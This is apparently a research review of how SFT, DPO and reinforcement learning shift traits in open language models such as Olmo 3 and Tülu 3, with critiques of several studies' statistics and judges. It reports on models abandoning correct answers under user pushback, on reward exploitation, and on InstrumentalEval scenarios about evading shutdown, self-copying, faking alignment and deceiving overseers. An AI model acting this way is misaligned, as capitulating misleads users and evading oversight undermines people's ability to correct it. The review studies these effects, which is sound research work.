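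The effect of preference tuning is harder to explain. OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 used similar preference data, but capitulation rose at the DPO stage in OLMo 2 and fell in Tülu 3. Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 also used similar preference data, but scores on Yang and colleagues' three benchmarks all rose for Olmo 3 and none rose for SmolLM3. These models also differ in base model, SFT data and size, so the general type of preference data is not enough to predict whether sycophancy will grow.

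## When a trait jumps at preference tuning, is the cause the objective or the data?

Olmo 3 7B became much more likely to abandon correct answers during DPO. That stage introduced a new objective and new data at once, so comparing the released checkpoints cannot separate their effects. Blank and colleagues therefore went back to the SFT checkpoint and repeated the stage many times, changing either the data or the objective. Because they controlled what changed, their work is closer to an experiment than to an observational study.

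### Learning from the difference between two models

Nearly half of Olmo 3's preference pairs come from a method called delta learning. A strong model (here Qwen3 32B) writes every chosen response and a weaker one from the same family (Qwen3 0.6B) writes every rejected response, so nobody has to compare individual responses.

The method comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), which found that preference tuning can improve a model even when both responses in each pair come from models no better than it. Training Tülu 3 8B's SFT checkpoint to prefer Qwen 2.5 3B's responses to Qwen 2.5 1.5B's raised its average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Training it instead on Tülu 3's own preference data, for which GPT-4o chose among the responses of much larger models, raised the average to 63.0.

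One of their smaller experiments shows how this can happen. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, which averaged 5.9 bold headings per response, on responses with fewer.

| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |

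SFT moved the model towards its examples. DPO moved it in the direction of the difference between the preferred and rejected examples, and far past both, until it formatted almost every word as a heading.

Geng and colleagues also analyze a simple classifier that learns to prefer one teacher's labels to another's. Training moves the classifier's parameters along the difference between the two teachers' parameters. Part of that difference points towards the correct labels, because one teacher is more accurate, and the rest reflects the teachers' other differences. They prove that these other differences rarely prevent the classifier from becoming more accurate. They could still change behaviour that accuracy doesn't measure, such as how readily a model backs down.

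### The gap between the teachers as a dose

Suppose model C writes every chosen response and model R every rejected one. Given two unlabelled responses a and b, one from each model, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a is the chosen one as

[p_C(a) / p_R(a)] ÷ [p_C(b) / p_R(b)],

where p_C and p_R are the probabilities the two models give to a response. DPO models the same odds as e^(r(a) − r(b)), where r is the implied reward. The reward that best fits the labels is therefore r(y) = log [p_C(y) / p_R(y)], apart from a constant for each prompt. In effect, DPO rewards a response for resembling C's writing more than R's.

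If teacher C gives in to pushback at a rate s_C and teacher R at a rate s_R, the reward for giving in is roughly log(s_C / s_R), which Blank and colleagues use as the dose. But they measured both rates on exam questions followed by an objection, while the preference pairs are mostly ordinary requests. The formula predicts the student's behaviour under pushback only if the teachers' differences on ordinary requests carry over to pushback, which doesn't follow from the algebra.

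To test this, they generated new responses to the delta-learning prompts with nine teachers from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families and trained 15 DPO models on different pairs. The log-ratio explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. The six runs shown here all started from an SFT checkpoint that gave in 12.5% of the time.

| Chosen teacher (its rate) | Rejected teacher (its rate) | Log-ratio | Student's rate |
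|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | 3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | −3.1 | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | −0.2 | 24.5% |
| Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | 0.2 | 6.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | 0.5 | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | −0.5 | 11.9% |

The top two rows use the same prompts, responses and objective, and differ only in which teacher's responses count as chosen. Reversing those labels took the student from 38.1% (35% in the paper's main text) to 0.6%, so the direction of the change must come from the labels. The student in the top row also gives in almost three times as often as the teacher it was trained to prefer. Imitation would not explain that gap, but it matches the runaway headings.

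The middle rows fit the theory poorly. Qwen3 14B gives in slightly less often than Qwen3 4B, yet training the student to prefer the 14B model's responses doubled the student's rate of giving in, and training it to prefer the 4B model's responses halved that rate. In this pair, the student's rate followed the teachers' size rather than their sycophancy. The OLMo 2 pair shows the opposite, since preferring the smaller but more sycophantic model raised the rate.

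In most of the other pairs, the larger teacher is also the more sycophantic one. In a regression on the published rates of all 16 single-pair runs, including the original Qwen pair, the log-ratio of the teachers' parameter counts explains about 82% of the variation, slightly more than the log-ratio of their sycophancy does. A student that learns to resemble a larger model may become better at following instructions, which could raise its score because several of the test's objections are orders, such as "Correct yourself immediately". Blank and colleagues have good evidence that the choice of teachers causes the rise, but much weaker evidence that the teachers' sycophancy is the reason.

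### Changing only the teachers in Tülu 3

Tülu 3's official preference data slightly lowered its rate of abandoned answers. When Blank and colleagues kept the SFT checkpoint and prompts but replaced the responses with ones from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, the rate rose from 11.4% to 27.0%. Training the same checkpoint on Olmo 3's preference data raised it to 28.6%. These results show that Tülu 3's curve differs from those of other model families in large part because of the source of the responses in its preference data. They also rule out a peculiarity of Olmo 3's SFT checkpoint as the cause of the jump.

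The effect depends on how the user objects, however. The rates above are for objections that don't propose another answer. Blank and colleagues also tried six messages that name a specific wrong option:

| Model | Objection names no alternative | Objection names a wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, SFT | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B, official DPO | 31.6% | 96.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B, reversed labels | 0.6% | 81.7% |
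| Tülu 3 8B, SFT | 11.4% | 71.4% |
| Tülu 3 8B, official DPO | 7.0% | 61.2% |
| Tülu 3 8B, DPO with Qwen3 teachers | 27.0% | 59.7% |

The experiments explain a rise in backing down under a bare objection, but they don't show that DPO made the models more deferential in general. When the user named an option, Olmo 3's rate had no room to rise. Tülu 3's rate did, but it fell by about as much with the Qwen3 teachers as with the official data. The student with reversed labels seems free of sycophancy under a bare objection, but not when the user suggests an answer. Blank and colleagues say the wording doesn't affect their conclusions, because models keep roughly the same order under both kinds of message, but these results give reason to doubt that.

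### Changing the objective

To separate the objective from the data, Blank and colleagues trained the Olmo 3 SFT checkpoint on the same preference data with methods other than DPO. Six of these methods are contrastive like DPO, meaning they treat chosen and rejected responses differently.

| Method | Rate of giving in |
|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 12.5% |
| SFT on the chosen responses | 21.3% |
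| DPO (official checkpoint) | 31.6% |
| APO-Zero | 32.4% |
| KTO | 33.6% |
| SimPO | 39.2% |
| IPO | 42.4% |
| ORPO | 44.1% |
| APO-Down | 44.5% |

The ranking of the contrastive methods means little, because they differ in learning rate and other settings. The APO-Down model also failed to give a usable second answer in almost half the conversations. But every contrastive method raised the rate at least as much as DPO did. ORPO and SimPO have no reference policy, so the rise doesn't require one.

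SFT on the chosen responses produced a little under half of DPO's rise. SFT used a learning rate five times as high, so undertraining probably doesn't explain the gap. The rejected responses therefore matter, even though DPO's objective steers the model away from them.

In this case, it is fairly clear that the data determine whether sycophancy rises or falls, as the label reversal shows, and that a contrastive objective makes the change larger than imitation would. It remains unclear why preference tuning did not raise sycophancy in SmolLM3, whose developers used a form of APO on similar pairs.

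### Looking for the examples responsible

Blank and colleagues found almost no sycophantic examples in Olmo 3's preference data, so there is little a developer could delete to prevent the rise. Only 4% of the preference pairs have more than one turn, and the user corrects a fact in just 11 of those. In all 11, the chosen and rejected responses both make the requested change.

They also had a language model rate how far each response endorses the user's position. Agreement was slightly less common in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones. When exactly one of the two responses endorsed a false claim, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time. Taken at face value, the pairs favour correcting a mistaken user, but the model trained on them became more likely to abandon a correct answer.

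Next they tried to find the pairs through the model's internal activations. They computed the average change in activations between the SFT and DPO checkpoints on the test questions, then looked for pairs whose chosen and rejected responses differ in the same direction. The original study of this method, *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, had filtered out 30,000 pairs and reduced another unwanted behaviour by 63%. In their experiment, filtering out 60,000 pairs did not reduce sycophancy.

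That failure is less informative than it looks, because about 75,000 randomly chosen delta-learning pairs were enough to reach the official checkpoint's rate, and at least 65,000 remained after the filtering. Even if the deleted pairs had contributed more than their share, the remaining pairs could have made up for much of their absence.

A fairer test compared small samples. Blank and colleagues wrote a system prompt telling the model to yield to social pressure, then scored each pair by how much the prompt raised the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. They trained one student on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs and another on 25,000 random pairs. With Olmo 3's training settings, the two were equally sycophantic, and with more aggressive settings they differed by less than 3 points. The same method did produce a more sycophantic student from an older preference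 dataset, so the method works. But it scores only the first 20 tokens of each response, so it could miss a difference that appears later.

The signal seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset, which also fits the way the student's rate rose with the number of pairs. The rate was 14.3% after training on 10,000 random delta-learning pairs, 27.3% after 50,000 and 33.0% after 100,000. The share of pairs on which the model preferred the chosen response followed a similar curve. Each student went through its data once, in batches of the same size, so the number of updates grew in proportion to the number of pairs, and these results can't separate the effect of more data from that of more optimization. Either way, the rate climbed steadily, as one would expect from reward exploitation, in a dataset where the response that agrees with a false claim is usually the rejected one.

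A thinly spread signal also limits what we can learn from measuring how sycophantic a dataset looks. Yang and colleagues found a direction for sycophancy in each model's activations and measured how strongly each training dataset activates it. In all three model families, the four highest-scoring datasets were SFT datasets. Since SFT data are far more plentiful, Yang and colleagues suggest that exposure to sycophancy may be greatest during SFT. This measure makes sense for imitation, but a contrastive objective responds to the difference between chosen and rejected responses. In the heading experiment, training on examples with only two or three headings produced 81.

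### Is this reward exploitation?

The rise in Olmo 3 doesn't fit the simple version of reward exploitation. There was no reward model to exploit, and responses that endorse a false claim are seldom preferred in the pairs. A deliberate product choice doesn't explain the rise either, because Ai2 adopted delta learning to improve general quality, and the data contain no examples that teach the model to back down.

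Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, do describe training on a single pair of teachers as reward hacking. If the chosen teacher uses a stylistic feature in a share p of its responses and the rejected teacher uses it in a share q, someone who sees only that feature can pick the chosen response with accuracy

½ + ½|p − q|.

If bold text appears in 80% of one teacher's responses and 30% of the other's, a guesser using only bold text can tell which teacher wrote which response in a pair 75% of the time, choosing at random when both or neither contain it. Adding more pairs from the same two teachers won't weaken this clue, but using a varied pool of teachers can.

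They tested the idea by regenerating the preference data for OLMo 2 1B. DPO on the original data, which came from many models and was ranked by a judge, raised the model's average benchmark score by 4.8 points. With data from single pairs of teachers, the average change was −0.1 points. Yet across the models they trained, those trained on single-pair data were about 27 percentage points better at telling chosen from rejected responses. For one pair of teachers, formatting alone perfectly separated the chosen responses from the rejected ones. Drawing responses from nine models without a judge improved on single pairs for three of four students, but still fell well short of the judged data.

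Curci and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, and their poor benchmark results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who matched judged data with a single pair. Still, Curci and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, which is that the student partly learns to prefer one author's responses when its designers wanted it to prefer better ones. If that author also backs down more readily, sycophancy can rise even if it is never rewarded in the training data.

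Some evidence suggests that the learned preference involves sycophancy. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) added a penalty to DPO that discourages the model's preference between two responses from depending on its internal representation of sycophancy. With the preference data unchanged, this reduced sycophancy in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Altering only the data or the loss had failed to do so. The simplest explanation is that the preference had relied on that representation, although a strong enough penalty might suppress sycophancy whatever its source.

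The rise is probably best described as an "unintended effect of optimization". As in reward exploitation, the proxy diverges from what the designers wanted. But here nobody could find a reward for the trait by reading the data, so an auditor who checks whether the labels favour sycophantic responses would wrongly clear this dataset.

### Why the SFT checkpoint is not a zero dose

Teacher models can also pass on traits before preference tuning begins. Olmo 3 Think's SFT data include reasoning traces from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, two models trained with reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 Think could therefore have inherited a trait that the teachers' rewards strengthened, and so could Olmo 3 Instruct, which builds on the Think SFT model.

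KL measured from the SFT checkpoint is zero at the start of DPO by definition, so it leaves out this earlier exposure. A rise in the trait with KL during DPO is still informative, but the SFT checkpoint is not an unexposed baseline.

Imitation can shift this behaviour, since SFT on the chosen responses alone added almost 9 points. To estimate how much of the trait the student inherited, researchers would at least have to test QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 on the same questions as the student, as Blank and colleagues did with their DPO teachers. They would still struggle to tell which stage of a teacher's training produced the trait.

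### What happens to habits learned in SFT

Some SFT habits have nothing to do with a teacher's rewards. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces odd behaviour in Tülu 3 to accidental patterns in its SFT data. For example, one mathematics dataset uses LaTeX in 23% of its prompts, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics data, and 65% of its responses call a Python library for symbolic mathematics. Tülu 3 cannot run Python, so it sometimes invents the output. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to ordinary mathematics problems without changing their meaning, the model used the library about 50% more often and got fewer answers right.

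This habit survived reinforcement learning on mathematics, even though the reward there depends on correct answers. A final model can therefore keep an unwanted trait that the reward discourages, if the dose is too small to remove it.

Murray and colleagues followed three other habits through the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints of Tülu 3 8B. The model gives shorter answers in Malay and Indonesian, omits any introduction when a prompt contains the words "Write a Python function", and uses a particular type of solution for elaborately framed mathematics problems. For each habit, they added the trigger to ordinary prompts and measured how much more often the behaviour appeared. The effects sometimes grew and sometimes shrank after SFT but generally did not disappear, and they found no simple rule that predicted the changes.

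Three habits in one model are limited evidence, but they show that a trait can drift after SFT without any obvious link to the reward. A modest rise in sycophancy between two stage checkpoints could be the same kind of drift. Murray and colleagues suggest looking at which features the DPO pairs favour, and this would be easy for these habits. For example, one could count how often the chosen and rejected responses in Tülu 3's published data omit an introduction before code, then check whether the difference predicts the change at DPO.

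## What changes step by step within one reinforcement learning run?

Step checkpoints from a single reinforcement learning run are the closest outsiders can get to a dose series, because the recipe stays the same while the model trains for longer. If a trait appears between step 200 and step 800, a new dataset cannot be the cause.

Other changes during the run could explain the results. The model's skills improve, its answers lengthen, and the mix of problems shifts because Olmo 3's training drops prompts that the model always solves. Neighbouring checkpoints also share nearly all of their training, so a series of 13 checkpoints is much weaker evidence than 13 separate runs.

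### Instrumental behaviour in Olmo 3 7B Think

In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tracked behaviour associated with instrumental convergence across 16 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B Think. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on, gaining resources and avoiding oversight, because these help with almost any goal. If reinforcement learning makes a model more goal-directed, such behaviour might become more common.

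InstrumentalEval is a benchmark of 76 scenarios about evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned, and deception. In one scenario, the model manages a project that has fallen behind and must report to a boss who may replace it. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1, and the instrumental rate is the share of the 76 responses that scored at least 0.5. This rate describes what the model writes and doesn't show that the model has a goal of its own.

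| Checkpoint | Rate | 95% interval | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5 | 0.303 |
| DPO | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7 | 0.387 |
| Step 50 | 38.2% | 27.6–50.0 | 0.368 |
| Step 75 | 40.8% | 29.0–51.3 | 0.396 |
| Step 100 | 36.8% | 26.3–48.7 | 0.366 |
| Step 125 | 35.5% | 25.0–46.1 | 0.372 |
| Step 175 | 34.2% | 23.7–44.7 | 0.376 |
| Step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9 | 0.420 |
| Step 275 | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7 | 0.388 |
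| Step 350 | 36.8% | 26.3–47.4 | 0.389 |
| Step 450 | 35.5% | 25.0–46.1 | 0.364 |
| Step 600 | 31.6% | 22.4–43.4 | 0.339 |
| Step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6 | 0.287 |
| Step 1,050 | 18.4% | 10.5–27.6 | 0.272 |
| Step 1,375 | 17.1% | 9.2–25.0 | 0.255 |
| Final | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7 | 0.224 |

Alparslan and colleagues conclude that the behaviour increases during DPO and early reinforcement learning, peaks near step 200, and then falls below its post-SFT level.

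### A rise at DPO and a fall late in the run

The evidence for a rise during reinforcement learning is weak. The rate rises 21 points between SFT and step 200, but 13 of those points come from DPO, before reinforcement learning starts. The other 8 points amount to six responses and appear only at step 200. The rate is 34.2% at the checkpoint just before step 200 and 38.2% at the one just after. Over the nine checkpoints from step 50 to step 450, it averages 38.0%, almost exactly the DPO model's rate. The simplest interpretation is that reinforcement learning did not change the behaviour for roughly 450 steps and then reduced it.

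Individual verdicts are also unstable, so a single high checkpoint is not very surprising. GPT-4o's verdict changed on 26 of the 76 scenarios between SFT and DPO, 18 towards instrumental behaviour and 8 away from it.

To test the shape of the curve, Alparslan and colleagues fitted two straight lines that meet at step 200. That is the highest point in the data, and putting the join there favours a rise followed by a fall. Even so, the fitted rise before step 200 is only about 3 points, and they claim statistical significance only for the later decline. (At least one published coefficient must be a misprint, because together they put the mean score at step 200 near 0.20, less than half the measured value.)

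The abstract gives p-values of 0.015 and 0.03 for the overall drop from SFT to the final model, while the results section gives 0.009 and 0.02 for the same two tests. Both are one-sided tests for a reduction, although the paper's original question was whether reinforcement learning causes an increase. The discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion. Thirteen scenarios lost their instrumental verdict between SFT and the final model and three gained one, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.02.

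That comparison covers both DPO and reinforcement learning. The change from DPO to the final model isolates reinforcement learning and is larger, with instrumental responses falling from 29 to 9. The paper doesn't list which verdicts changed between those two checkpoints, but even in the least favourable case, where none of the 9 scenarios were among the 29, the two-sided p-value is about 0.002. The late fall in GPT-4o's scores is therefore real, but it may not reflect a fall in the behaviour itself.

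### Responses cut off at 1,024 tokens

Alparslan and colleagues limited every response to 1,024 tokens. Olmo 3 Think models write a reasoning trace before they answer, and their responses averaged more than 10,000 tokens during reinforcement learning. Ai2's evaluations allow 32,768 tokens and remove the trace before scoring. Many responses in the study could have hit the limit before the trace ended, even though a scenario about a late project needs less reasoning than a competition mathematics problem. GPT-4o would then have scored only the beginning of the trace, with no final answer.

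On the training prompts, the 7B model's responses became slightly shorter at first and then slowly lengthened. If the same happened on these scenarios, the length limit would have cut off more of the later checkpoints' responses, including devious plans near the end. The rate would then fall even if the model's inclinations had not changed. A similar limit probably accounts for many of the missing answers in Sahoo and Shenk's legal experiment.

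Truncation can explain the whole decline only under fairly specific conditions. Suppose GPT-4o finds instrumental behaviour in 60% of complete responses and 5% of truncated ones. The share of complete responses would then have to fall from about 60% at DPO to 12% in the final model, so nearly half of all responses would have to grow past the length limit. If nearly all responses were already too long at DPO, further lengthening would make little difference, and the decline would reflect a change in how the traces begin.

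Alparslan and colleagues don't report how many responses reached the limit or list truncation as a limitation. Since they saved the responses, they could count those that stop at exactly 1,024 tokens. Repeating the whole test with a higher limit would take only 1,216 responses.

They also used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, so each checkpoint gave one response per scenario. Sampling several responses per scenario would show how much the verdicts vary by chance and whether step 200 really differs from the neighbouring checkpoints.

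### The second judge and the wording of the prompts

Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the same responses as a check on GPT-4o. The two judges agreed on 68.8% of verdicts on average, ranging from 55.3% at step 200 to 88.2% for the final model. Alparslan and colleagues take this as support for the direction of the final result, but not for the exact rates.

The agreement figures don't support even the direction of the change. At nine checkpoints, including SFT and the final model, agreement equals exactly 100% minus GPT-4o's rate, and at six others it is within three responses of that. This would happen if Gemini found almost no instrumental behaviour at any checkpoint. The scores also fit this explanation, because the average gap between the judges at SFT is 0.303, the same as GPT-4o's average score, so Gemini's scores must have been close to zero. Agreement is highest for the final model simply because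 GPT-4o's rate is lowest there.

The whole curve thus depends on one judge. Gemini may have scored much more strictly, or a technical fault may have turned its scores into zeros. Human ratings of a sample of responses would help show which judge is more accurate.

Alparslan and colleagues also checked whether the wording of the prompts could explain the curve. They labelled 41 prompts as harmful in tone and 35 as neutral, and added labels for prompts that serve a good cause or present people as obstacles. Together the labels explained 15% of the variation in scores. In a second check, they trained a classifier to predict a prompt's tone from its scores across the checkpoints, and repeatedly removed the patterns it relied on. Its accuracy fell from 75% to 51%, while the average score at every checkpoint stayed the same to three decimal places.

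Such an exact match is suspicious, because removing patterns from the scores would normally shift the averages at least slightly. If they subtracted each checkpoint's average before removing the patterns and added it back afterwards, the averages could not have changed, no matter how much the wording affected the scores.

Every checkpoint received the same prompts, so wording alone can't create a difference between checkpoints, but it could determine which prompts account for the change. One scenario includes a request that a model organizing a climate conference describe steps that people "may not immediately notice", which is close to requesting the behaviour. If the rate moved mainly on prompts like this one, the curve would measure how readily the model goes along with a leading question. Separate curves for the harmful and neutral prompts would show whether this happened.

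### The larger model and possible causes

The 32B Think model's rate also fell, from 35.5% after SFT (interval 25.0 to 46.1) to 22.4% in the final model (13.2 to 32.9). Seventeen scenarios lost their instrumental verdict and seven gained one. The published one-sided tests give p-values of about 0.03, but a two-sided test on those 24 changes gives 0.06, so support for a decrease is modest. There is no DPO or step checkpoint at this size, so the results don't show whether the larger model's rate also rose first.

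If the decline is real, its cause is unclear. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that training on checks of mathematics and code gives a model little reason to seek power, and that a constraint towards the reference policy limits how far it can move. This describes Olmo 3's reinforcement learning poorly, because it has no KL penalty and uses a language-model judge for about a fifth of its prompts. Alparslan and colleagues did not test two other possible explanations. The judge may have given devious answers lower scores. The 7B model's IFEval score also rose from 75.9 to 88.2 during this stage, and following instructions more closely may lead a model to volunteer fewer schemes.

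### Two runs without a judge

Olmo 3's RL-Zero-Code run is simpler to interpret because it starts from the base model and rewards only working code. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) tested five checkpoints from this run on a memory task. The prompt pairs ten names with ten tasks, adds distracting text, and asks which task belongs to one of the names. Over 2,400 steps, correct recall fell from 59% to 51%. With 300 trials per checkpoint, the fall is about twice its standard error if the trials are independent.

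Training on code doesn't reward the model for forgetting which task belongs to whom, so the model is probably losing a skill that the training neglects. This loss resembles the lower averages in the Tülu 3 team's narrow GSM8K runs. A trait can therefore change steadily with dose even if the reward doesn't favour it.

Ravulapalli and Chadha also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the correct pairing from the model's internal activations. The probe's accuracy showed no trend across the five checkpoints, so the model may have kept the information while using it less often. However, they report elsewhere, apparently for the same run, that the accuracy of a probe retrained at each checkpoint fell from 86.4% to 79.2%. The p-values in that analysis imply seven checkpoints, so the two results probably come from different sets of checkpoints. The raw results for this series are not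 public, so outsiders can't resolve the conflict.

A probe trained once on the base model and then left unchanged fell further, to 71.4%. Tracking a trait through activations could therefore mislead researchers. A direction that represents sycophancy well in the SFT model may fit later checkpoints less well, so its signal could fade even if the model remains just as sycophantic.

The other series comes from Tülu 3.1 8B, whose reinforcement learning also uses only programmatic checks. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how widely the model's internal representations spread out. For many texts, they took the model's last-layer activations at the final token and found the share pᵢ of the total variance along each principal direction. Their measure, RankMe, is

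RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

RankMe is 4 when four directions share the variance equally and about 1.2 when one has 97% of the variance and the others have 1% each. In Tülu 3.1, RankMe rose during SFT and DPO, then fell steadily throughout reinforcement learning.

Li and colleagues also measured the model's pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, on competition mathematics problems. After 2,400 steps, the model beat the DPO model it started from at pass@16 but did worse than both the DPO model and intermediate checkpoints at pass@256.

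As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose reinforcement learning raises the success rate per attempt on an easier problem from 10% to 80% and lowers it on a harder one from 1% to 0.1%.

| Average over both problems | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| pass@16 | 48% | 51% |
| pass@256 | 96% | 61% |

The same training looks helpful or harmful depending on the k in pass@k, so whether a dose-response curve goes up or down can depend on a test setting. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational, and they don't show that the narrower representations caused the loss at pass@256.

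Each of these series also follows only one run. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) trained three small base models on GSM8K with five random seeds each, using either SFT or reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. They measured how well other models could guess the answer from part of a reasoning trace. For the Llama and Gemma models, traces were harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after SFT, even when the reader was the same model trained with another seed. This did not happen with Qwen. Sullivan and Koller conclude that the runs had drifted in different directions. They compared selected checkpoints rather than a series of steps, but their result suggests that a trait the reward ignores could rise smoothly in one run and fall in the next.

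### What a rise and fall can mean

A curve that changes direction does not rule out reward exploitation, because even a fixed reward can produce one. Suppose 79% of a model's responses are plain and earn nothing, 20% show an unwanted trait and earn one point, and 1% are excellent, lack the trait and earn two points. The ideal RLHF solution then gives these results at increasing pressure λ:

| λ | Rate of the trait | Average reward |
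|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.22 |
| 1 | 39% | 0.49 |
| 2 | 53% | 0.91 |
| 3 | 45% | 1.37 |
| 4 | 26% | 1.70 |
| 5 | 12% | 1.88 |

The trait spreads as long as responses with it earn more reward than the average response. Just after λ = 2 the average passes one point, and excellent responses then displace those with the trait. Someone who measured only λ = 0 and λ = 5 would conclude that the reward discourages the trait, but they would conclude the opposite if the developer had stopped at λ = 2. The apparent direction of the effect depends on the stopping point, which developers choose for other reasons.

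Olmo 3's 32B Think model scored 69.1 on AlpacaEval after SFT, 78.6 after DPO, 74.2 after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, and 69.1 again after 2,300 steps, when Ai2 released it as Olmo 3.1. Comparing only the first and last scores would suggest that DPO and reinforcement learning had no effect on this benchmark. The score rose under DPO and fell under reinforcement learning, which has a different objective, so the four values don't form a single dose-response curve.

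The three stage checkpoints alone also show most of the rise and fall in instrumental behaviour, with rates of 25% at SFT, 38% at DPO and 12% in the final model. Comparing only SFT with the final model misses the increase at DPO. The step checkpoints show that the rate fell only after about the first third of the run. A trait whose reward was clearly below average should have started to decline at once. The delay could mean that the trait's reward was close to average at first, or that the mix of training problems shifted. It could also have occurred because responses grew longer and gradually ran into the token limit.

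Researchers could test the first possibility directly, since Ai2 has published the judge's instructions. They could use Qwen3 32B, the original judge, to score responses with and without the trait from steps 50, 450 and 1,375. If the reward explains the curve, the two groups should score about the same at the early steps, and the responses with the trait should score lower by the end. They could also test TU Darmstadt's extension of the 7B run to see whether the decline continues at higher doses.

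## Do diversity and other traits follow the same pattern?

If heavier optimization made models worse in general, many unwanted traits would increase together across the same checkpoints. Output diversity, or how much a model's responses to one prompt differ, is a useful trait to compare with sycophancy. Researchers have often found that post-trained models give less varied responses than base models, although none of the published rewards gives responses a higher score for being similar.

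### Where Olmo 3 loses variety

Karouzos and colleagues measured response diversity in 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3: the base model, three Think models, three Instruct models and six RL-Zero models. Each model wrote 16 responses to every prompt in 15 tasks, from school mathematics to fiction. They removed the Think models' reasoning traces and scored only the final answers.

Their main measure uses a separate model that turns each response into a vector, so that responses with similar meanings get similar vectors. Diversity is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of responses, so a score of 0 means that all 16 say the same thing. Averaging the published scores over the 15 tasks gives this picture:

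| Lineage | Base | Think SFT | Instruct SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 0.32 | 0.12 | – | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Instruct | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

Think loses 62% of the base model's diversity at SFT and little afterwards. Karouzos and colleagues report that Instruct loses 38% at SFT and a further 23% at DPO, both as shares of the base model's diversity. Instruct SFT started from the Think SFT model and restored some diversity, which DPO then removed, so these figures don't show that Instruct SFT did more damage than DPO.

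They attribute the difference to data. Two teacher models wrote the Think SFT responses, while the Instruct SFT data came from a broader set of sources. This is plausible, but they did not vary the number of teachers, and the two datasets differ in other ways. Some of the variety that Instruct SFT restored consists of mistakes, since accuracy on GSM8K fell from 92% to 73%. But correct answers also became more varied, so mistakes explain only part of the increase.

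Reinforcement learning changed diversity in opposite directions in the two lineages. In Think, diversity rose on 13 of the 15 tasks, which undid about four fifths of the small loss during DPO. In Instruct it fell slightly, and GSM8K and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, account for nearly two thirds of the fall. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning without a KL penalty can partly reverse a loss of diversity, but neither lineage had a KL penalty, so its absence can't explain why diversity rose only in Think.

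The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average. Most of them also changed little in test performance. They solved 50 to 61% of GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, so their high diversity may partly reflect a small effective dose. The Olmo 3.1 code run is an exception. Its first-attempt success on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 2% to 67%, while the 16 programs it wrote for each problem were at least as varied as the base model's. Reinforcement learning can evidently change a skill greatly without making the full set of responses more alike.

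### Different measures of variety disagree

A second measure, the Vendi score, applies the same entropy formula as RankMe to the similarities between responses. It estimates how many of the 16 responses are distinct, from 1 if all are identical to 16 if all are unrelated. It fell from about 3.4 for the base model to 1.8 for the final models, and from 6.9 to 2.6 for fiction.

Variety of wording often moved in the opposite direction from diversity of meaning. On the fiction prompts, a score based on distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the final Think model, while diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. During reinforcement learning, wording became more uniform on nearly all tasks, while the Think model's diversity of meaning rose slightly. In both cases, someone who measured only wording would be wrong about the direction of the change in meaning.

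Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without a reasoning trace, to test whether reasoning first causes the loss of diversity. On most tasks diversity barely changed, and they conclude that the loss is in the model's weights. Summaries are an exception. For summaries of forum posts, the final model's diversity rose from 0.16 to 0.32 without reasoning, close to the base model's 0.35. But a language-model judge preferred these summaries to the reference ones only 12.5% of the time, compared with 38.2% when the model reasoned first, so much of the added diversity may come from bad summaries.

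### Removed errors and genuine sameness

A model that makes fewer mistakes will give more similar answers, which is not a harm. To separate this effect from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among all responses and among correct ones only. On GSM8K, diversity fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the final Think model for all responses, and from 0.135 to 0.050 for correct ones. The drop among correct responses (0.085) is 70% of the drop among all responses (0.121).

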